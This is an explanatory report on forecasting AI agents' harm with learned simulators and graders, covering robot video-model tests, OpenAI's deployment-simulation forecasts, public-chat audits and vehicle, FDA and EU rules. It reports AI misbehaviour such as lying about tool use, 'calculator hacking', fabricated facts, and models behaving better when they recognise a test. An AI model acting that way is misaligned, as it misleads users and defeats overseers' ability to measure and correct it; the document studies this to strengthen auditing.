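For a robot, the simulator is usually a video model. The policy receives camera images and chooses a movement, and the video model generates the images that would follow, from which the policy chooses its next movement. A person, or a language model that can process images, then watches the video and decides whether the robot completed its task. For a software agent, a second language model can write the results of the agent's tool calls, and a grader reads the transcript. In both cases the simulator is the dynamics model and the grader supplies the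 learned reward. Developers can often run the same policies outside the simulator afterwards, so these predictions are easier to check than those in healthcare.

### Robots in a video model

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (December 2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to predict what four cameras would show as a two-armed robot moved through a given series of poses. They tested eight versions of a policy that follows written instructions. The tests covered five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated run started from real camera images and lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. The study also included more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

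The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were too low. A developer could use these results to pick the best version, but not to state how often it would fail.

The team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least and the unfamiliar objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it was based on only a handful of conditions. All the policies did badly when the robot had to handle unfamiliar objects, so they were hard to tell apart.

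Choromanski and colleagues also searched for unsafe behaviour. They generated scenes in which the danger depended on both the image and the instruction. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

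This shows that a video model can reveal real hazards without putting anyone at risk, but it doesn't provide a harm rate. To calculate one, an auditor would also need the simulator's rates of false alarms and missed accidents, and a test in which scenes appear as often as they do in actual use. The team instead chose these scenes because they were dangerous. The simulator also still makes errors when simulating contact, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

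### Later comparisons with real robots

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared simulated scores with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on tests of real robots. They ran eight policies in a video model for 30 seconds at a time, starting from the first images of RoboArena's trials, and had GPT-4o score the 4,186 videos from 0 to 5. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard and a rank correlation of 0.970. The two rankings were almost the same, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight would lower the rank correlation from 1 to 0.976.

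Part of this success came from the grader. A video model sometimes makes an object vanish after the robot has picked it up, and a grader that only records success or failure would count this as the policy's failure. Jeon and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to check the wrist-camera view for such glitches, judge progress from the fixed cameras, and give partial credit. With success-or-failure scores, the rank correlation fell to 0.922. The partial scores make the ranking more reliable, but they are not success rates. The instruction could also lead GPT-4o to overlook a real mistake, such as a dropped object, by treating it as a glitch.

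Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an operating room. The policies' simulated scores in these settings had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. This shows that the simulated ranking stayed much the same when the surroundings changed, but not whether the real ranking would, because no robot was tested in a real mine or spacecraft for comparison.

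*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, by Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), used a much smaller video model that runs on a single consumer graphics card. For each task, the training data were about 600 recordings of a person operating the robot freely, collected in around six hours. The researchers compared simulated and real scores for four types of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks. The correlations were strong, but on three tasks the policies tended to score slightly higher in the simulator than in reality. Each score was an average over 20 starting positions similar to those in the training data. An 80% success rate measured in 20 trials has a standard error of nine percentage points, so this test could not have shown that the simulator predicts success rates precisely.

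*DreamDojo* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.995, between simulated and real success rates. The test covered one task, packing fruit, in 20 scenes, and compared versions of a policy saved during training. Such versions can differ greatly in skill, which would make a high correlation easier to get.

The bias was downward in the Veo study, but Wang, Syed and colleagues found a slight upward bias in most of their tasks. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to measure the bias with real trials.

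### Successes that did not happen

A simulator's success rates can correlate perfectly with real success rates even when the simulator misses failures. Suppose that, for every policy, it turns one in five failures into a success and gets everything else right. A policy with a true success rate of $s$ then has a simulated rate of $s+0.2(1-s)$, so policies that really succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time appear to succeed 36%, 60% and 84% of the time. The correlation is exactly 1 because the simulated rate is an increasing linear function of the true rate.

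*DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) measured this kind of error with a conventional physics simulator, RoboTwin 2.0, in place of real robots. Four policies each attempted 60 cases in RoboTwin, and 96 of the 240 attempts succeeded. The researchers then gave the starting images and recorded actions to two video models, and people judged the resulting videos without knowing which model had made them. Using RoboTwin makes the comparison cheap and repeatable, but it doesn't test whether RoboTwin or the video models match reality.

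With Ctrl-World, an existing video model, 26 of the 144 failures looked like successes. In a typical case, the gripper misses an object but the object rises with it anyway. Another 13 of the 96 successes looked like failures. These errors partly cancelled, so the average success rate was only 5.4 percentage points too high. The correlation across combinations of task, policy and setting was 0.86. The researchers' own model, DreamTrue, turned 12 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures. Its average success rate was off by 0.4 points, and its correlation was 0.964.

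That small bias depends on how often the policies succeed. The table shows the success rates each model would predict if its error rates stayed the same for better and worse policies.

| True success rate | Predicted by Ctrl-World | Predicted by DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 8% |
| 40% | 45% | 40% |
| 95% | 83% | 85% |

DreamTrue's false successes and false failures cancel out at the experiment's 40% success rate. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, DreamTrue would count about three times as many failures as actually occur. The correction formula for graders can fix this if the auditor knows DreamTrue's error rates for the policy under audit.

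An audit would also be harder than this test, in which the video models received the full sequence of actions that each policy had taken in RoboTwin. In a full rollout, the policy chooses its actions based on the generated images, so a small error in an image can lead it to choose a different action.

The false successes come partly from the training data. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a video model has few examples of a missed grasp. DreamTrue's training addresses this by altering recorded movements so that the robot may miss. No real video shows what would have happened after the altered movement, but people can recognise an impossible result, such as an object floating after a failed grasp. Li and colleagues trained a reward model on such judgements and used it to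 improve the video model. In 160 tests with altered movements, the share of videos with implausible interactions fell from 48% to 6%.

The remedy makes the dynamics model depend on a learned reward, which was correct about 83% of interactions in separate videos. Li and colleagues warn that it could give high scores to videos that look plausible but are physically wrong, especially when something blocks the camera's view. A plausible video can also show the wrong outcome. If a cup slips from a gripper, for example, a video of it landing upright and a video of it breaking would both look plausible.

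*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) simulated altered movements in LIBERO, another conventional simulator, and added the results to the training data. On one set of 53 failed runs, the comparison model rated 28% too optimistically, while the model with this extra training did so for 11%. The equivalent for a real robot would be to collect real failures.

*WorldFailBench* (2026) tested whether seven video models reproduce the type of failure, the stage at which it happens, and the conditions under which a policy starts to fail. A model could match success rates well and still get these wrong. In one example, moving a basket made the policy's success rate collapse in the reference environment, but the video model still predicted high success. The type of failure matters for safety because missing a cup and knocking it onto someone lower the success rate equally, though the second may injure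 a person.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tested a simpler kind of simulated trial on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes the method, called Deployment Simulation. The full results are in a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method has five steps:

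1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix a grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

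This is a single-step rollout of a new action in a real situation. The grader judges the reply itself, so the auditor doesn't have to predict how the user would respond. The old model still influences the test because it wrote the earlier replies in each conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or unsafe replies about self-harm, and the other nine included lying about tools. The data excluded business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not apply to those.

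OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for five of the 20 categories, including the most and least accurate forecasts for GPT-5.4.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
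| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would roughly triple. It was far less accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This behavior was 21 times more frequent than predicted, while assuming that the old rate would continue would have been off by a factor of only about three.

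The forecast and the outcome can also agree when both are wrong, because the same graders produced both rates. Suppose the true rate per 100,000 replies is 10 in reality and 2 in the simulation, but the grader wrongly flags another 30 in each. The measured rates are then 40 and 32, which differ by a factor of only 1.25, while the true rates differ by a factor of 5. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

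### Did the simulation beat simpler forecasts?

OpenAI's usual safety tests include a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and the simulation predicted whether the rate of a problem would increase or decrease. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts.

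The comparison covers only harmful content, and nine of the 13 cases come from models that OpenAI had released before the team ran the analysis. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were on extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so it predicted no change. An auditor also can't know in advance which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

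A forecast that every rate will stay the same is harder to beat. Before looking at the outcomes for GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a score that measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts. The simulation did better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did not beat it on average (p = 0.66). Most of the shortfall came from calculator hacking, and the two average scores would have been nearly equal without that category.

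In 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast, which assumes the new model will have the old model's rates. But selecting these categories puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, because by definition it is off by at least that factor in all of them. The simulation was better in only three of the other nine categories. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves very differently from the old one. For a small update, the old rates may predict just as well.

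The team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone had looked at the outcomes. The results above use the April forecasts, with corrections made after the outcomes were known. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the difficult prompts or the no-change forecast.

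### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people send the new model different prompts. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then had it write new replies to its own users' prompts. If $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rate of misbehaviour in those replies, then

$$\frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{forecast}}}=\underbrace{\frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{own}}}}_{\text{environment}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r_{\text{own}}}{r_{\text{forecast}}}}_{\text{prompts}}$$

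The first ratio compares real and simulated replies to the same population of prompts. The second compares new prompts with old ones inside the same simulation. The two errors can offset each other. If the environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of 3 and the old prompts make it too high by a factor of 2, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5.

For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging because developers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. They can also measure the environment error before a release by simulating the current model on its own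 recent conversations.

The small effect of the prompts may not hold for larger changes. All the models in the study were successive versions of the same product, and a new tool or a much more capable model could change what people ask for. Rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For a typical category, this weekly variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although updates to the model's instructions may have contributed to it. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations.

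### Rare and unknown failures

OpenAI says the method, as tested, can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, 200,000 simulated replies would have a 37% chance of containing no example. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Simulating more conversations would help, as would the methods described earlier for making rare failures more common in tests. But neither would reveal a failure that occurs only when people use an ability the old model didn't have.

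The method can also find problems that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before that model's release. It was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Because this is a single, fairly common problem found in hindsight, it is limited evidence that the search would find others.

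### Simulated tools for coding agents

Single replies poorly predict the behavior of an agent that edits files and runs programs, since each tool result affects what it does next. An auditor can't let an unreleased agent act on live systems, because it could leak data or cause damage during the test. ToolEmu (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) avoids this risk by having a language model imitate the tools.

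Williams and colleagues extended the idea to about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had been the agent in the original sessions, and GPT-5.5 took over for the simulated ending. Another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. It had four aids:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same command;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
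- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

To test realism, the researchers gave a discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had revised the instructions for both the tool simulator and the discriminator over eight rounds, so the improvement did not come from an unusually easy test.

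A simulation can look realistic without predicting harm. Suppose an agent deletes important files in one of every 10,000 real sessions, but the simulated tools always block the deletion. If the sessions are otherwise identical, even a perfect discriminator would mistake the simulated ending for the real one 49.995% of the time, so the simulation would get a nearly perfect realism score despite missing every deletion.

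A single tool result can also be realistic but wrong. "Permission denied" and "file deleted" are both normal responses to a command, and an observer who doesn't know the state of the computer can't tell which is correct. The correct response determines whether the command did any harm, and the response the agent sees can change what it tries next. The original session is least helpful when the new agent takes a very different path, which may be when accurate results matter most to the audit.

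A better test is to compare rates of misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates with simulated tools and in real sessions, and OpenAI describes the rates as "just about, within error bars". The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. However, the published comparison with real sessions covers only GPT-5.4, which produced the original sessions, so it doesn't test how well simulated tools predict a new agent's behaviour.

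### Audits with public conversations

An outside auditor usually has no access to a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether a public collection, WildChat, could replace them. WildChat contains a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these, had five newer models write the final reply, and compared how often the models misbehaved with the rates in ChatGPT.

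The public data gave less accurate but still useful forecasts. In the main paper's comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The worst errors were much larger than the average, and Sheahan and Carroll had to allow a factor of 11 in either direction to include 95% of the forecasts.

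WildChat is least useful for auditing agents. The six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, had errors about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. This isn't surprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which may show that a false statement was deliberate. When the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for replies that concealed the model's uncertainty roughly tripled.

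Auditors can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mainly measure common faults, such as made-up facts, even though Petri's scenarios target more serious ones. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, might also favour OpenAI's models, although using an older OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the ranking. There were no real misbehaviour rates for the other companies' models, so the agreement doesn't show that either method predicts those rates.

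### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary conversations but in only 1 of every 10,000 that it judges to be tests. If it recognises 99% of the tests, an auditor will measure a rate of about 1 in 9,000. If it instead judges 5% of both real and simulated conversations to be tests, it will misbehave in about 1 in 1,050 of each.

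Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test. The copy classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for thoughts about how people were overseeing it. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 62% of cases in traditional tests for scheming and 76% in traditional tests for reward hacking. Replayed conversations therefore avoid much of the distortion caused by artificial tests. They have this advantage because everything the model reads before it replies comes from a real conversation.

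This evidence has two gaps. Having a copy of the model classify a finished transcript can show that the model is able to recognise a test, but not whether it did so while acting. A model could also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly, which would also make graders that rely on written reasoning worse at detecting deception.

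Simulated tools could expose the simulation in ways that a replayed chat doesn't. For example, a file might change between two readings even though nothing edited it. An agent that noticed this could act more carefully for the rest of the session, and the audit would then underestimate its risk. Comparing the current agent's behaviour with real and simulated tools can reveal this problem, but a more capable successor might still notice clues that the current agent missed.

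## What do regulators accept as evidence?

Regulators of cars and medical devices already accept some simulated evidence. The most detailed rules for simulated tests of an agent cover self-driving cars, and a United Nations forum adopted them on 24 June 2026.

The forum passed two versions of the same requirements, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains how they differ legally. No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. These parties require official approval before a car is sold, and they recognize each other's approvals. GTR No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. It applies in a country only after that country writes it into its own law.

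Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that there are 62 parties, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a start date about a month after the vote, which doesn't match the formal notice for No. 185.

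The forum can establish a GTR by vote without such a waiting period, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Each country then decides what to adopt. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until July 2027.

### What a virtual test has to show first

Under the UN rules, a self-driving car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Road tests alone could hardly prove this before approval. If such drivers cause one fatal crash per 100 million miles, then by the rule of three a manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its car is no worse. A fleet of 100 test cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 60 years to cover that distance.

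Car manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and road tests. Simulation can cover thousands of variations of a dangerous situation, and track tests can check some of them with a real car. Road tests add unscripted traffic, but they rarely produce the most dangerous situations.

A manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible before a simulated result counts. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, writes that the draft rules required manufacturers to state what their simulation software can be used for, along with its limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They also had to estimate numerical errors and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software, so he has an interest in strict rules. But carmakers read the draft the same way. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation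 (2026), which represents them in the United States, complained that the credibility requirements even covered the qualifications of individual staff.

The draft did not specify how accurate a simulator had to be. London explains that the simulator's quality had to be proportionate to the risk, and suspects that regulators avoided a threshold because accuracy depends so much on how engineers set up a simulation. The Alliance objected that without a benchmark for "sufficient" validation, testing could go on indefinitely. A manufacturer could also document that its simulator misses half of all near-collisions, and the authority would have no benchmark for deciding whether that was acceptable.

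### The safety case, and checks by the authority

The manufacturer presents its evidence in a safety case, which Inside Global Tech (2026) describes as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. One claim might be that the car stops for pedestrians at night. The argument would be that it detects them early enough in every kind of lighting it may drive in, and the evidence would come from simulated crossings and a smaller number of track tests. An authority or designated assessor reviews the case and checks whether the scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

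The rules for automated driving systems leave a lot to judgement. According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A guidance document should make the assessments more consistent, but the forum won't vote on it before March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

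The drafters of that guidance still had proposals to settle this spring. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the standards body SAE wanted assessors to be able to name scenarios the manufacturer had left out and ask for more evidence. The European Commission proposed that an authority could run its own confirmatory tests virtually, provided that they stay within what the simulator can do, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the authority uses the manufacturer's simulator, the test can expose a false report but will repeat the simulator's mistakes.

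After approval, the manufacturer has to keep monitoring its cars. According to Sandhu and colleagues, it must report critical events promptly, file follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. The rules also assume that the software doesn't learn while driving. This matters for an audit because the approved policy then stays the same until the next software update.

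Monitoring can show whether the forecasts made before approval were right, but only if the reports include how far the cars drove. Consumer Reports (2026) asked NHTSA to require this, since ten crashes in a million miles is 100 times the crash rate of ten in 100 million.

Crashes are also too rare to give quick feedback, so regulators are looking at warning signs such as following too closely. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, which means it ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. The measure is useful, but normal driving is so much more common that most alarms would probably still be false. A warning sign of this kind is a proxy outcome and needs the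 same checks as a learned reward.

### Earlier rules for driver assistance

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, covers systems that help to steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Its main forms of assessment are an audit of the manufacturer's documents, physical tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring in use. An annex sets out principles for judging the credibility of virtual tests. The new rules for self-driving cars go further and make simulation one of the three main kinds of test. Simulator errors can also do more damage in these cars, because there may be nobody on board ready to correct a mistake that the simulator missed.

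The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, including criteria for virtual tests. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls these criteria general and qualitative. It compares five frameworks for judging simulations, including the EU's, and finds that all of them judge one model at a time. None has a settled method for assessing several models working together.

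This gap matters for an audit that uses both a learned simulator and a learned reward, because separate reports on the two models don't show whether their errors occur together.

### How the FDA judges a computational model

In November 2023 the FDA published final guidance on computational models in applications for medical devices. It starts from the decision that the model should inform. Applied to GLUCOSE, the insulin-dosing agent, the steps would look like this:

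1. The question of interest is what the developer needs to know, such as whether GLUCOSE causes severe low blood sugar in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.
2. The context of use says what the model will do and what other evidence there will be. For example, simulated patients might help to decide whether a supervised trial can begin.
3. Model risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.
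4. Verification checks that the software solves the model's equations correctly.
5. Validation compares the model's predictions with real measurements.
6. Uncertainty quantification works out how much the results could change because of uncertain inputs and parameters.

The same simulator can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. If it only helps to choose which of five agents to run silently alongside clinicians, a mistake wastes time. If it replaces the clinical trial, a mistake could kill patients, so the developer needs much stronger validation. The UVA/Padova simulator is a precedent for the narrower use, since the FDA accepts it in place of animal studies but human trials must still follow.

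The guidance covers models built on physics or known biological mechanisms, and excludes standalone machine-learning models. UVA/Padova fits that description, but the patient model that Wang and colleagues trained on hospital records does not. A developer could still follow the same steps for a learned model, but verification would reveal much less, because the code can run as intended even when the network has learned the wrong response to a high dose.

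In January 2025 the FDA issued two draft guidance documents that do cover AI. The one on drugs applies to AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It reuses the concepts of question of interest, context of use and model risk, then asks the developer to plan the credibility tests, carry them out, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate. The draft on devices describes what to submit for a device that contains AI, including its data, testing and monitoring plans. Neither draft sets an acceptable error for off-policy evaluation or for a learned simulator. Even final FDA guidance doesn't bind developers, but a developer who departs from it has to persuade the agency that another approach is sound.

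### What EU law requires of platforms and high-risk systems

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year, and also before they deploy any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, children and people's mental health. The assessment must consider how the platform's recommender system contributes to them.

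The European Commission has enforced the duty to assess risks before launch. In April 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok over a scheme in France and Spain that gave users points for watching and liking videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had launched the scheme without first assessing the risk of addiction, especially for children. TikTok withdrew the scheme, and that August it made a binding commitment not to bring it back in the EU.

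The law doesn't specify how a platform should estimate such a risk, so a platform could use off-policy evaluation, simulated users, a survey or expert opinion. The platform would need to measure addiction or distress, not just clicks, because none of the listed risks is a loss of clicks. For a function that nobody has used, that measure would have to come from a model or from small tests with volunteers.

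The EU's AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that were defined in advance and suit the system's purpose. This is closer to a statistical standard, and it prevents a provider from choosing the threshold after seeing the results. But the Act does not specify whether the threshold for a severe overdose should be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, or how confident the provider has to be.

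An agent like GLUCOSE would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's high-risk category includes AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Ordinary recommender systems and coding agents aren't automatically high-risk, although some uses would be, such as ranking job applicants.

As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so the dates that apply to a planned submission may have changed.

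Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act specifies a standard for off-policy or simulated estimates. The AI Act leaves technical details to European standards, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. The Digital Services Act relies more on yearly independent audits.

### Who can rerun the estimate?

The developer usually holds everything needed to repeat an estimate, including the logs, the agent, the simulator and the reward model. Car regulation has long worked this way. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the manufacturer supplies the mathematical model for a virtual test. In healthcare, however, hospitals hold the patient records and may be unable to release them even to the developer's auditor.

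EU law gives some outsiders access to companies' data and algorithms. Auditors under the Digital Services Act can see all the data they need for the audit, and the Commission can order a platform to explain its algorithms and give access to them. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to apply for internal data to study systemic risks. Under the AI Act, national authorities can obtain the training and test data of a high-risk system. These rights don't guarantee that anyone can rerun an estimate, because a platform may never have recorded the probability of each recommendation, or a company may have changed its grader since the test.

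Rerunning can also mean running the developer's code on the developer's data, or training new models on other records. The first checks for arithmetic mistakes and invented results, but in the earlier example of hidden frailty it would produce the same wrong harm rate. Training new models would repeat the mistake unless the other records included frailty.

Access also has drawbacks. The Alliance warns that the draft driving rules could expose trade secrets and private information. The hospital or platform can protect its records by running the auditor's code on its own computers and releasing only the totals, but the auditor then has to trust that the data are complete. Outsiders can rely on public data instead, but their forecasts are less accurate, as the test with public chats showed.

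### What a submission should contain

None of these rules includes a checklist for a learned simulator with a learned reward. The following list is an inference from the rules and from the errors described in earlier sections, not a legal requirement:

1. **The decision.** The exact version of the agent, the harm in question, the highest acceptable rate, and what the agent would be allowed to do if it passed.
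2. **The logs.** Who chose the recorded actions, with what probabilities, and what information they had that the logs lack.
3. **Coverage.** The effective sample size, the share of the agent's behaviour that the logs don't cover, and the highest harm rate possible if all of that behaviour were harmful.
4. **The simulator.** Errors over full-length rollouts, including real failures, and a list of situations in which nobody should rely on it.
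5. **The reward or grader.** Who supplied the labels, and how often it misses harm or raises false alarms on this agent, with the number of labelled runs behind each rate.
6. **The combined error.** A range for the final harm rate that allows the two models to be wrong in the same direction.
7. **Selection.** How many agents the developer compared, and whether the final estimate used models and data that played no part in training or choosing the winner.
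8. **Forecasts.** Predictions for the first real runs, written down in advance, and the results of any earlier forecasts made with the same method.
9. **Materials for a rerun.** The code, model files, grader instructions and random seeds, with access to the logs or a way to run an auditor's code on them.

The sixth item would require the most new work from developers who now test each model separately. The eighth would require little work and give regulators the track record that healthcare almost entirely lacks.

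### Supporting evidence or sufficient evidence?

One argument for accepting these estimates is that a regulator who refuses them must still decide whether a first trial can begin, but with less information. Simulation can reveal hazards before an agent encounters a patient or a pedestrian, as it did in the Veo tests, even if it can't predict the exact rate of harm.

Accepting learned reward and dynamics models as the only evidence is much harder to justify. The party seeking approval normally builds both models, and the agent may have learned to do well in them. Consumer Reports fears that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if nobody independent checks them. The Alliance replies that outside testers may lack the technical ability to assess a self-driving car across all the situations it could meet, and that reviews of a company's internal processes depend on the reviewer's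 judgement.

Both concerns can be valid. A reviewer who lacks the skill to question a simulator adds little protection, but an expert developer still has a stake in the result. The problem gets harder as systems become less transparent. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN drafting group to consider specific rules for cars in which a single AI model does all the driving, because the decisions of these cars are hard to inspect and their behaviour can be hard to reproduce.

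How much weight an estimate deserves also depends on what happens if it is wrong. An estimate with wide margins of error may be enough for a first stage in which clinicians review every dose, as long as the margins accurately reflect the uncertainty. For unsupervised use on 100,000 patients, an error of 0.1 percentage points could mean 100 more severe overdoses than predicted, so the regulator would need real results from the earlier stages of a staged release.
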